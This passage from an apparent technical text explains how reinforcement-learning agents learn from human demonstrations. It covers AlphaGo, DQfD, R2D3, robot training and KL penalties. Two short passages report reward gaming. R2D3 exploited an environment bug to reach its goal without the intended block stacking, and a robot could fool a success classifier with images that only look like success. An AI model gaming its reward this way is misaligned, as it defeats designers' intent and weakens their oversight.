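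Impatience raises a similar difficulty. A person might prefer 10 now to 15 tomorrow, yet prefer 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days. Dividing each reward by one plus the delay in days gives this pattern, because the rewards are then worth 10 and 7.5 in the first choice, and 0.32 and 0.47 in the second, with the smaller reward listed first. It is not obvious whether choosing 10 now shows a goal or a weakness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that when people discount the future in ways like this, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy.

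A more modest approach starts from a known goal and infers only what the demonstrator avoids. In one experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an algorithm first learned how people walk to a target across an empty floor. It then looked for forbidden squares that would explain why 16 volunteers took different paths when they had to go round an obstacle. It inferred enough forbidden squares to make crossing any part of the obstacle unlikely, but three of the squares it inferred were outside the obstacle. A more sensitive setting would have identified more of the obstacle, but could also have produced more false alarms.

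The inference here depends largely on the comparison with an empty floor, which shows what the same task looks like without the thing being avoided. Jeon and colleagues describe a case with no such comparison, in which a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have kept off the carpet on purpose. That inference is reasonable only if the carpet offers a quicker route, because otherwise people had no reason to walk on it.

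A person can also supply evidence beyond the demonstrations themselves. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have the user rank groups of demonstrations, and infer from the ranking which constraints matter and how severe each violation is. If someone ranks walks across a lawn well below walks around it, the ranking shows that they don't keep off the lawn merely out of habit.

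Without such evidence, the choice should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Walking round an unimportant lawn wastes two steps. If the damage from crossing would be as bad as 4 extra steps, the robot should cross only when it estimates a chance below 50 percent that the lawn matters. If the damage would be as bad as 100 extra steps, the limit is 2 percent. An agent that treats the walks only as a hint doesn't make this calculation, so it will cross the lawn as soon as it discovers that this is quicker, unless the designer's reward penalizes crossing.

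## Demonstrations as starting policy, training data and starting states

When a designer has written a separate reward, the agent can learn from a demonstration without keeping the demonstrator's habits. The designer can train a starting policy on the demonstration, keep it in the agent's training data, or begin some attempts from states that the demonstrator passed through. None of these methods has to change the reward, although several well-known systems add an imitation penalty that does change the objective. The methods also differ in how the demonstration still influences the agent when training ends.

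### A starting policy from human games

The simplest method is behaviour cloning followed by reinforcement learning that uses only the reward. Even an inaccurate clone can be useful. On the ten-choice lock, a policy that picks the right option 57 percent of the time at each step opens the lock about once in 276 attempts, compared with about once in a million for random play.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo's first network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. They then copied its weights into another network and trained the copy by policy gradient in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward depended only on the result of the game.

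The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that runs 100,000 simulated games per move. The best earlier network trained only to predict human moves had won 11 percent against Pachi.

If AlphaGo had consisted of this network alone, human games would have supplied only its starting weights. But the full program also searches through possible continuations, and human games kept a permanent place there. To decide which move to explore next, the search adds a bonus to each move's estimated value, in proportion to

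P / (1 + N),

where P is the probability that a policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Silver and colleagues got better results when P came from the original imitation network than when it came from the stronger copy. Their tentative explanation is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

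Using human games this way can delay when the search tries a good move, but can't rule the move out. Suppose two moves look equally valuable, and the network gives one a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.001. After about 400 visits to the more human-like move, its bonus falls below 0.001 and the search tries the other one.

Human games were much less useful for training a network to predict the winner. A network trained on the server games memorised many of their results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Training on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games.

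### AlphaGo without the human games

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and started from random play (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

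That score doesn't show that the human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also changed much of the program. AlphaGo Zero used search during training, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search selected. A newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

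Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games alone. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. This is a fair comparison of imitation with self-play, but it doesn't show how well imitation works as a starting point, because the human-trained network had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

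AlphaGo Master allows a closer comparison because it combined AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and architecture with human games and human-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. This suggests that human games gave no lasting advantage in Go, although the features could account for some of the gap. According to Silver and colleagues, training without human data takes only a few hours longer.

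The two approaches also led to different knowledge. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn the ladder, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early, but it came to prefer some previously unknown corner sequences.

Hints are unusually easy to do without in Go, because one player wins even when both play randomly, so the first games already contain differences in reward, whereas an agent at the ten-choice lock has no equally weak opponent to beat. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that human examples can be unnecessary where self-play supplies a reward signal from the start, but weak evidence about tasks where beginners never succeed.

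### Curated reasoning and DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar comparison between two language models trained from the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the use of a set format. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics and programming problems, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, followed by further rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning.

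The "Zero" in R1-Zero means less than it does in AlphaGo Zero, because R1-Zero's base language model had already learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, including many worked solutions. R1-Zero lacked only the curated examples. Its progress shows that a model with this background can find rewarded reasoning without another set of demonstrations, but not that a model that starts by producing random text could do the same.

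Besides helping R1 find correct answers, the curated examples conveyed a preference for legible writing, which a reward for correctness does not encourage. Later training can move the model away from this preference without reducing its reward, so a starting policy does not reliably preserve it. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly reduced performance. If readers need to follow the reasoning, consistent language is part of the goal, and the lower score on correctness alone is a tradeoff for pursuing it.

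R1 went through more stages of training than R1-Zero, so the differences between the finished models can't all be due to the curated examples.

### A clone that disappears

Reinforcement learning can also destroy a cloned policy before the policy has been useful. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) encountered this when they trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They used an actor-critic method, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns by shifting towards actions with higher estimated reward.

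Behaviour cloning produced a fairly skilled actor but left the critic untrained. The critic's arbitrary estimates destroyed the actor's skill in the first round of reinforcement learning, and the final result was no better than cloning alone. Training the critic on stored data beforehand didn't solve the problem, because that data didn't include the actor's own attempts.

AlphaGo's policy network avoided this difficulty because it could learn directly from the result of each game. The usefulness of a starting policy therefore depends partly on the algorithm that trains it after imitation. Good demonstrations may seem to bring no benefit because the policy lost what it had learned from them when the algorithm changed.

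### Demonstrations in the replay memory

Cloning uses a recording once, but an off-policy method can keep learning from it throughout training. It stores moves in a replay memory and repeatedly learns from random samples of them. Each entry contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.

A recorded move shows how the environment responds to an action, even a bad one, so using it in an ordinary Q-learning update doesn't change the objective. For example, if the replay memory contains the faulty record of the lock, the agent learns that this sequence earns 0, whereas cloning the same record would train a policy to repeat it.

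*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) used a permanent store of this kind in DQfD, an Atari agent. A person played each of 42 games three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded moves per game. The agent trained on the recordings alone for 750,000 updates, then began to play and added its own moves to the memory. When the memory was full, new moves replaced the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations.

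Recorded moves alone make a poor basis for this first stage, because a person tries few of the 18 possible actions in any one state. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for the next state, which may be an arbitrary number for an action that nobody has tried. The error then spreads to earlier states. To prevent this, Hester and colleagues added a margin loss:

J = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E).

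Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the estimates are 2.0 for the demonstrator's action and 1.5 for the best alternative, the loss is (1.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 0.3. The loss is zero only when the estimate for the demonstrator's action exceeds every other estimate by at least 0.8. Ibarz and colleagues penalized departures from an expert's choices in the same way.

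DQfD kept applying the margin loss to its recordings after it began to play, so this part of the method was more than a hint. Suppose that in a recorded state the demonstrator's action has a true value of 1 and another action has a true value of 1.5. Training minimises the squared error of each estimate plus the margin loss, all with equal weight. The total is lowest when the estimates are 1.5 for the demonstrator's action and 1.0 for the better one, so the agent chooses the worse action. If the squared errors are weighted more than twice as heavily as the margin loss, the better action gets the higher estimate. The agent can therefore learn to depart from the recording, but it needs stronger evidence than it would if it learned from reward alone.

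### What DQfD gained

The demonstrations helped most at the start. Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored an otherwise similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat imitation alone in 39 games. Imitation alone never matched the demonstrator, but DQfD exceeded the demonstrator's best recorded score in 14 games.

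DQfD's gains on the hardest games were small in absolute terms. It averaged 50.8 points in Pitfall, where no earlier agent had scored above 0, and 4,740 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 3,706.

In Road Runner, the margin loss didn't limit the agent to human play. Agents usually reach very high scores in this game by exploiting a scoring feature that people don't use. DQfD had only 5,574 recorded human moves, with a best score of 20,200. DQfD stayed ahead of the agent without demonstrations for 36 million steps and matched it after that, so the human recordings caused no visible lasting harm.

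Still, much of DQfD's gain came from its margin loss, an imitation loss added to the objective. When Hester and colleagues removed it, the agent scored lower at the start and improved more slowly on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. They also tested two earlier methods that put the same recordings in the replay memory but used no imitation loss. Both did much worse than DQfD and another agent with an imitation loss.

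This is evidence against relying on stored demonstrations alone, at least in this algorithm. It doesn't show that the imitation loss was needed throughout training, because the comparison removed it entirely, including from the first stage, where it was needed to keep untried actions from receiving unrealistic estimates.

All the agents in this comparison also trained on a compressed version of the game score, in which a reward r became log(1 + r), with the sign kept for losses. A reward of 25,000 then counts as 10.1 and a reward of 10 counts as 2.4, so five rewards of 10 are worth more than one of 25,000. Hester and colleagues had a good reason for the change, since the usual practice of capping every reward at 1 would have made a reward of 10 equal to one of 25,000. But the compression altered the objective independently of the demonstrations, and in some games it could have changed the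 best policy.

### Imitating only where it helps

Nair and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of imitation without holding the agent to the demonstrator's level. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and put them in a separate replay memory. Each update used 128 recorded moves and 1,024 of the agent's own. The actor then had an additional loss on the recorded moves:

L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², counted only where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)).

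The imitation loss measures the distance between the demonstrator's action a and the action π(s) that the agent would choose. A condition called a Q-filter drops this loss wherever the critic gives a higher estimate to the agent's own action. If the critic estimates 0.6 for the recorded action and 0.5 for the agent's, the loss moves the agent's action towards the recorded one. If the estimate for the agent's action later rises to 0.7, the loss no longer applies in that state.

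The filter works like annealing, but separately for each state and without a fixed schedule. Its usefulness depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic overestimates the value of the agent's own action, the agent loses useful guidance. The agent keeps copying a mistake when the critic overestimates the demonstrator's action instead. Further experience can correct either estimate.

The method also used Hindsight Experience Replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the position the object reached had been the goal. This lets the agent learn from failures, but it can't help much if the arm never grasps a block. With hindsight replay and no demonstrations, the agent had no success at stacking. Demonstrations also helped it learn a simpler pushing task about four times faster and a sliding task about twice as fast, even though only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations had succeeded.

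The table gives success rates on the stacking tasks. The sparse reward depends on whether every block is in place, while the step reward increases with each block placed. In the last column, some training attempts also began from states in the demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Filtered imitation with reinforcement learning | The same, with recorded starting states |
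|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse reward | 65% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 blocks, sparse reward | 1% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 blocks, sparse reward | not tested | not tested | 1% | 54% |
| 4 blocks, step reward | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 blocks, step reward | not tested | not tested | 49% | 50% |
| 6 blocks, step reward | not tested | not tested | 4% | 32% |

These figures are medians of each run's best performance. The results for three blocks come from five runs per method, those for four and five blocks from two, and those for six blocks from one. The advantage over cloning is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 4 and 32 percent in the last row is weak evidence.

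The step reward made the task easier to learn but also introduced a new way to fail, which was to stop stacking early. It pays −1 plus the number of blocks in place, so an agent with three blocks in place receives 2 per step. A fourth would raise this to 3, but if the tower topples and leaves only one block in place, the agent receives 0. Ignoring the time the attempt takes, trying for the fourth block raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, which an agent can't do early in training. Without the imitation loss, the agent added one block and then stopped. The loss kept it trying to add more until it succeeded often enough for the attempts to increase its reward.

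The filter had a less consistent effect. It sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on longer tasks. Nair and colleagues suggest that the step reward gave the agent enough information to depend less on flawed demonstrations.

### Recordings without an imitation loss

R2D3, an agent from DeepMind, learns from stored demonstrations without a separate loss for imitating the demonstrator's actions. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) gave it a network with memory and trained it by Q-learning on a mixture of its own experience and recorded human demonstrations.

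They tested it on eight new tasks, called the Hard-Eight, set in a simulated three-dimensional world. In each task, the agent has to complete a sequence of steps to reach a large apple. In the Baseball task, it must find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor to open a door, and walk through to the apple. The agent sees only what is in front of it, and positions and colours change with every attempt, so replaying a recorded sequence of actions won't work.

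Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations for each task. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and did better than the average demonstrator on four. Behaviour cloning learned none. R2D3 without demonstrations never received a positive reward in at least 10 billion training steps on each task. The baseline that Gulcehre and colleagues label DQfD also learned none, but it was R2D3 without its memory. Its failure therefore shows that memory is important in these tasks and is little evidence about the margin loss.

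R2D3 usually did best with surprisingly few demonstrations in its training batches. On four of the six tasks it learned, the best results came from drawing each item in a batch from the demonstrations with probability 1/256. With 32 items per batch, about one batch in eight included a demonstration. On the other two tasks, all the proportions tested worked about equally well. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a higher proportion of demonstrations may cause the agent to fit them too closely.

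A small amount of recorded experience changed how R2D3 explored. In one task, the agent has to push a block of the right colour into a recess. After about 5 billion steps, long before it solved this task regularly, R2D3 was spending more time away from the walls and moving the blocks more often, while the agent without demonstrations wandered at random. In Baseball, R2D3 learned to pick up and raise the bat before it had earned any reward. A natural explanation is that the recordings raised its value estimates for states that lead to the apple, so it began to seek those states out.

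The number and quality of demonstrations still mattered. On a task that requires throwing an object across a gap, only 54 percent of the demonstrations succeeded, and no agent learned the task. Every agent learned it after the team added 30 more demonstrations.

### A strategy nobody demonstrated

In another Hard-Eight task, the agent is meant to stack two blocks so that one stays in contact with a sensor on the wall, which keeps a door open. All the demonstrators did this. R2D3 instead exploited a bug in the environment, where pressing a block against the sensor in a particular way kept the sensor active after the block was gone. This let the agent reach the apple without stacking anything.

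The recordings had helped the agent explore, but they didn't show that stacking was required. A policy that had to stay close to human behaviour would have been less likely to exploit the bug, but also less likely to find a legitimate improvement, such as R2D3's more efficient handling of the bat in Baseball.

A designer who keeps demonstrations out of the objective therefore gives up some protection against mistakes in the reward. After the DeepMind team fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack the blocks. They could fix it because people watched the agent and recognised that it was doing something unintended, which they could not have seen from its high score alone.

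### Demonstrations that choose some of the actions

Recordings can also guide the collection of new data. In *Exploration-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Demonstration Guidance for Robot Control* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2020), the agent compares its current state with those in a set of 1,000 recorded state-action pairs. If the nearest recorded state is close enough, the agent takes the recorded action plus a little noise. Otherwise it follows its own policy. The guidance stops once the agent's average reward reaches the demonstrator's.

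The agent learns from the reward that the guided actions produce, so the recordings affect its experience but not its objective. If the agent never catches up with the demonstrator, guidance can continue until training ends, but the deployed policy acts without it. On a task where a simulated car must build up speed to climb a hill, the same learning algorithm learned almost nothing without guidance. The evidence is preliminary because each result averages three simulated runs. For most tasks, the recordings also came from another trained agent, and these are probably easier to copy than a person's.

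### Starting near the end

A recorded demonstration also contains states on the way to success. In a simulator, the designer can start an attempt from any of them, which shortens the agent's search.

Suppose attempts at the ten-choice lock begin with nine correct choices already entered. The agent needs 4 tries on average to find the last one. Attempts then begin after eight correct choices. If the agent remembers what it has learned, it again needs about 4 tries to find the ninth choice. Working back to the beginning takes ten stages and about 40 tries, compared with about a million for random search.

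Tries are longer in later stages, so the agent makes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 choices in total. For a lock with twenty choices, the same method takes 80 tries and 840 choices, whereas random search takes about a trillion tries. The total number of choices grows roughly with the square of the lock's length, rather than exponentially as in random search.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, found this quadratic growth in a similar toy task and then applied the method to the full game. They recorded one demonstration, which lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points, with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Training started near the end of the recording. When at least 20 percent of attempts equalled or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on, the algorithm moved the starting point slightly earlier.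 The demonstrator's score was used only to decide when to move the starting point, and the agent's reward still came from the game.

When the starting point reached the beginning of the game, the agent no longer needed the demonstration. It scored 74,500, the best published result at the time. It collected more diamonds than Salimans and Chen had, and in one place it used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about. DQfD had scored only 4,740 on the same game, but the comparison isn't equal because Salimans and Chen could restart the game from any recorded moment and trained a large network for two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

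Salimans and Chen could do only one full run because of the computation required, so the result doesn't show how reliable the method is. The method also needed careful tuning. If the agent acted too randomly, it made too many mistakes to match the demonstration over a whole game, and if it acted too predictably, it stopped finding improvements. They found no settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall.

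### What the starting states leave behind

Starting episodes from recorded states temporarily changes the agent's objective, even though the reward function stays the same. During training, the agent maximises expected reward from a selection of those states instead of from the normal start. A policy that acts optimally in every state is best under both objectives, but a network with limited capacity may do well from later states at the expense of earlier ones. Moving the starting point back to the beginning restores the original objective.

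The trained policy can still depend heavily on the recorded route. Salimans and Chen tested this by making the game repeat the agent's previous action with 25 percent probability at every frame. The average score fell from 74,500 to about 10,000, and to 8,400 when the agent instead took a random action one percent of the time. They observed informally that such disturbances also lower human scores, though by less. The agent had learned to win from states close to those in the recording, and small disturbances moved it to less familiar states.

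Nair and colleagues chose starting points at random from their demonstrations instead of moving gradually backwards from the end. This helped most with four blocks and the sparse reward, raising the success rate from 1 to 54 percent. It also helped with six blocks but lowered success rates on the easier tasks. They attribute this to recorded starting states giving the agent too much experience of late stages and inflating the critic's estimates. Salimans and Chen, by contrast, found the gradual backward movement essential. It was probably less necessary for Nair and colleagues' arm because training also included an imitation loss and, on the longest tasks, a reward for every block.

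A faulty recording causes a different problem. If the lock recording has a mistake in the seventh choice, an attempt that begins after the mistake can't succeed, however well the agent acts. An attempt that begins just before the mistake has four choices left to find, which takes 256 tries on average. Salimans and Chen's rule would move the starting point past this useful position, because the faulty recording earns 0 and every failed attempt equals that score.

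The method also requires a simulator that can restore a chosen state. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, point out that restoring a state may be impossible when the agent receives only images or sees only part of its environment. Their recordings contain some of the demonstrator's states but no actions, so they can't use cloning and reward the agent for being in states that resemble the recorded ones.

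They argue, citing Ng and colleagues' theorem, that this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged because it depends only on the state. But the theorem covers rewards for a change in potential, not for being in a state, so an agent could collect more reward by waiting in a recorded state than by finishing the task. The designer can restore the original objective only by reducing the bonus to zero, which their method allows.

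### Demonstrations, corrections and reward on real robots

A physical robot can't practise for billions of steps, and nobody can return it instantly to the middle of a task. Nair and colleagues estimated that learning to pick and place a single block would take about six hours of real robot time, and said their harder tasks needed too much experience to be practical outside simulation. More recent systems reduce the amount of practice needed by having a person correct the robot during training.

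In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on physical tasks such as assembling parts of a computer. A person first demonstrates the task, and a classifier trained to recognise success from camera images supplies the reward. The person can take over when the robot gets into trouble during practice, and the system stores these corrections with the demonstrations. The learning algorithm draws equally on this human data and on the robot's own experience.

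Nothing penalizes the robot for departing from what the person did. The person intervenes less often as the robot improves, so the amount of guidance follows the robot's needs. Luo and colleagues report that the trained policies succeeded more often and worked faster than policies trained by imitation on a comparable amount of human data. The imitation policies also had human corrections, so the result supports using reward, not merely more demonstrations. However, the reward is only as accurate as the classifier, and a robot could learn to produce images that look like success without completing the task.

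The company Physical Intelligence (2025) combines the same ingredients differently in its π\*0.6 model, which it tested on tasks including making espresso and folding laundry. A separate network, trained on successful and failed attempts, estimates whether an action improved the robot's prospects. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, each labelled "better" or "worse", and is always given the "better" label when the robot is in use. The company reports that this made the robot faster and more reliable than training on demonstrations alone.

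Actions from human corrections receive the favourable label, whatever the network estimates. This is sensible when the operator is more skilled than the robot, because a few corrections affect training immediately. But if the robot has found a better method than the operator's, the rule still trains it towards the correction. Luo and colleagues' system would instead store the correction as another piece of experience and value it by the reward that followed.

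## Permanent penalties for departing from demonstrations

Nair and colleagues' imitation loss switches itself off wherever the agent seems to have found a better action than the demonstrator's. Many other systems charge the agent for departing from demonstrations whether or not it has found something better. They usually do this with a KL penalty, a cost for making the policy's action probabilities differ from those of a fixed reference policy. If the reference is a clone of the demonstrator, the objective becomes

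J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch from the block tower example. Here it is the average of log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) over the actions the agent takes. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward the agent needs to justify a departure of a given size.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single choice among several actions, the best policy has a simple formula. Writing out the averages gives

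J(π) = Σ π(a) [ R(a) − β ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) ].

Now define a policy π\*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(a) and substituting the result into J leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the only optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole rollouts.

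Suppose the reference answers a hard question correctly 1 percent of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The optimal policy answers correctly 2.7 percent of the time at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 0.2, and 99.6 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 1, an agent that was always correct would score 1 − ln 100 ≈ −3.6, while the unchanged reference scores 0.01, so training the always-correct agent further on this objective would make it worse at the task.

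The penalty therefore fails the test with wrong advice. Suppose the designer has 96 copies of the faulty lock record. Before cloning, the designer adds one imaginary observation of each of the four options so that none has zero probability. The clone then picks the recorded option with probability 97/100 and each of the others with probability 1/100, so it enters the real code about 0.76 percent of the time. If we treat a whole code as a single choice, the optimal policy at β = 1 opens the lock 2 percent of the time and copies the faulty record 73 percent of the time. It opens the lock more than half the time only if β is below about 0.2.

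Designers can put the penalty in the reward or in the loss, the quantity the training algorithm minimises. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that developers traditionally subtract it from the reward. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, instead adds it to the loss. The optimum is the same either way, but with GRPO the demonstrations don't appear in the reward function, so someone who checked only that function could mistake them for a hint when they were part of the objective.

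### How much the demonstrations can save

Tiapkin and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, worked out what this method guarantees. Their agent clones N demonstrations, then searches for a policy that nearly maximises the penalised objective. They judge that policy by the real reward alone, and prove that

shortfall in reward ≤ ε_expert + ε_search + β · KL(expert‖clone).

The shortfall is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the highest possible expected reward. The first term on the right is the expert's own shortfall, and the second is the gap between the best penalised score and the one the search reached. The third is the added shortfall from an inaccurate clone.

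The proof starts from the expert's policy, which the agent could have chosen. That policy's penalised score is the expert's reward minus β times the policy's distance from the clone. The agent's chosen policy has a penalised score at most ε_search lower. Since the penalty can only lower a score, the agent's real reward is at least as high as its penalised score.

This theorem guarantees little more than matching the demonstrator. In the hard-question example, the demonstrator's shortfall is 0.99, so even with a perfect clone and a perfect search, the bound is 0.99 for every β. The actual shortfall is 0.97 at β = 1 and 0.004 at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty can let the agent far outperform the demonstrator.

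The savings come from the search. Tiapkin and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to at most 1/(βε), where ε is the shortfall the designer will accept, so a stronger penalty makes the search shorter. More demonstrations make the clone more accurate, with an error that falls roughly as 1/N. The designer can then raise β in proportion to N without increasing the last term of the bound. For a given task, the number of attempts is therefore at most proportional to

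1 / (N · ε²),

compared with 1/ε² without demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound, and halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples it.

The expert's shortfall must also be no more than ε/2. For the faulty lock record the shortfall is 1, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. Adding more bad demonstrations makes the problem worse. With 996 copies of the record instead of 96, β would have to fall below about 0.14 for the optimal policy to open the lock most of the time, but the rule for good demonstrations would raise β about tenfold.

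These results apply to an algorithm that deliberately tries the actions it is least sure about, in tasks with a limited number of states or a simple linear structure. When the number of states is limited, the bound on attempts also grows with the sixth power of the number of steps. For ten steps that factor alone is a million, so the formula is much more useful for understanding how the saving scales than for predicting how many attempts an agent will need.

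Tiapkin and colleagues remark that one can also view the penalty as an auxiliary reward inferred from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. On that view, the demonstrations are evidence of the goal, even though the designer used them to save time.

### AlphaStar's pull towards human play

DeepMind's StarCraft agent AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained this imitator on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from the imitator's.

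The penalty was meant to help the agent explore. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so reward alone discourages it from trying. It is also very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use aircraft well. The penalty discourages the agent from abandoning strategies that people use, including those it can't yet play well.

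Vinyals and colleagues tested the different uses of human games in a simplified setting, with one map, one match-up and limited training. The ratings are on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with an added reward for following sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

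Reinforcement learning from an imitated starting policy gained only 84 points over imitation alone, and adding the penalty gained another 380. This is strong evidence that an imitated starting policy wasn't enough here. Vinyals and colleagues report no run in which they gradually withdrew the penalty, so the result doesn't show that it had to be permanent.

The penalty also didn't limit AlphaStar to the level of the people it imitated. The final agent ranked above 99.8 percent of human players, compared with 84 percent for the imitator. An agent can evidently get much stronger while choosing mostly among actions that people also take. But AlphaStar might have won more games with a weaker penalty late in training.

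Human play may also have supplied part of the goal. AlphaStar's interface allowed some actions that are hard for people, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues say the agent didn't seem to exploit this, and they credit the influence of human data. A reward for winning would not by itself discourage such actions. Their evidence is fairly informal, since it is a statement by a professional player who is also one of the paper's authors.

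### Protecting skills that don't pay yet

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used a temporary penalty in the video game Minecraft. They collected about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, which don't record the players' keypresses. To infer these, they trained a separate model on about 2,000 hours of recorded play. They then trained an agent to imitate the play in the videos, using the inferred keypresses. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with rewards for the items needed along the way.

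Random exploration almost never succeeds in this setting. Even when the agent is already facing a tree, it must attack 60 times in a row to collect one log. An agent that attacks half the time would do this once in 2^60 tries. An agent trained without imitation earned almost no reward.

The cloned agent had a different problem: it could forget skills it had learned from the videos. It might have learned something about smelting iron, for example, but it can't smelt until it has gathered wood, stone, ore and fuel. While reinforcement learning improves its wood-chopping, the changes to the network can erase its ability to smelt, because no reward yet depends on it. The penalty preserves such skills until they become useful.

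With the penalty, the best agent reached a reward of about 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of episodes, compared with 12 percent for people given the same objective. Without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 of the roughly 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate for the agent without a penalty and chose the best of five settings. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

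No fixed penalty coefficient worked well, because a high one kept the agent from optimising the reward properly and a low one didn't protect its skills. Baker and colleagues therefore started the coefficient at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration. This halves it about every 1,400 iterations and leaves less than 1 percent of it after 10,000, so the demonstrations have almost no weight in the objective later in training.

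Baker and colleagues also measured the difference as KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over what the reference would do. This reverses the more common KL(π‖π_ref), which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes as the default in the original GRPO and in popular training software. The common version penalises an agent for doing things that demonstrators rarely did, while Baker and colleagues' version penalises it for giving up things that demonstrators often did.

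In the block tower example, an agent that stacks slowly half the time and otherwise copies the expert gets an infinite penalty under the common version, because the expert never stacks slowly. The reversed penalty is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it is better suited to protecting old skills while the agent learns new ones. The formula for π\* doesn't apply to the reversed version. On the hard question at β = 0.1, the optimal policy is right 90 percent of the time under the reversed penalty and 99.6 percent under the common one.

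### When staying close is part of the goal

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that for language models the penalty belongs in the objective, whereas so far it has looked like a hint with an unwanted side effect. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the text with the highest reward, or texts tied for the highest, even if the reward measures quality perfectly. If one poem has a reward of 1 and another has 0.99, the optimal model never writes the second. With a penalty at β = 0.1, and two poems that are equally likely under the reference, the optimal model is only about 1.1 times as likely to write the first as the second.

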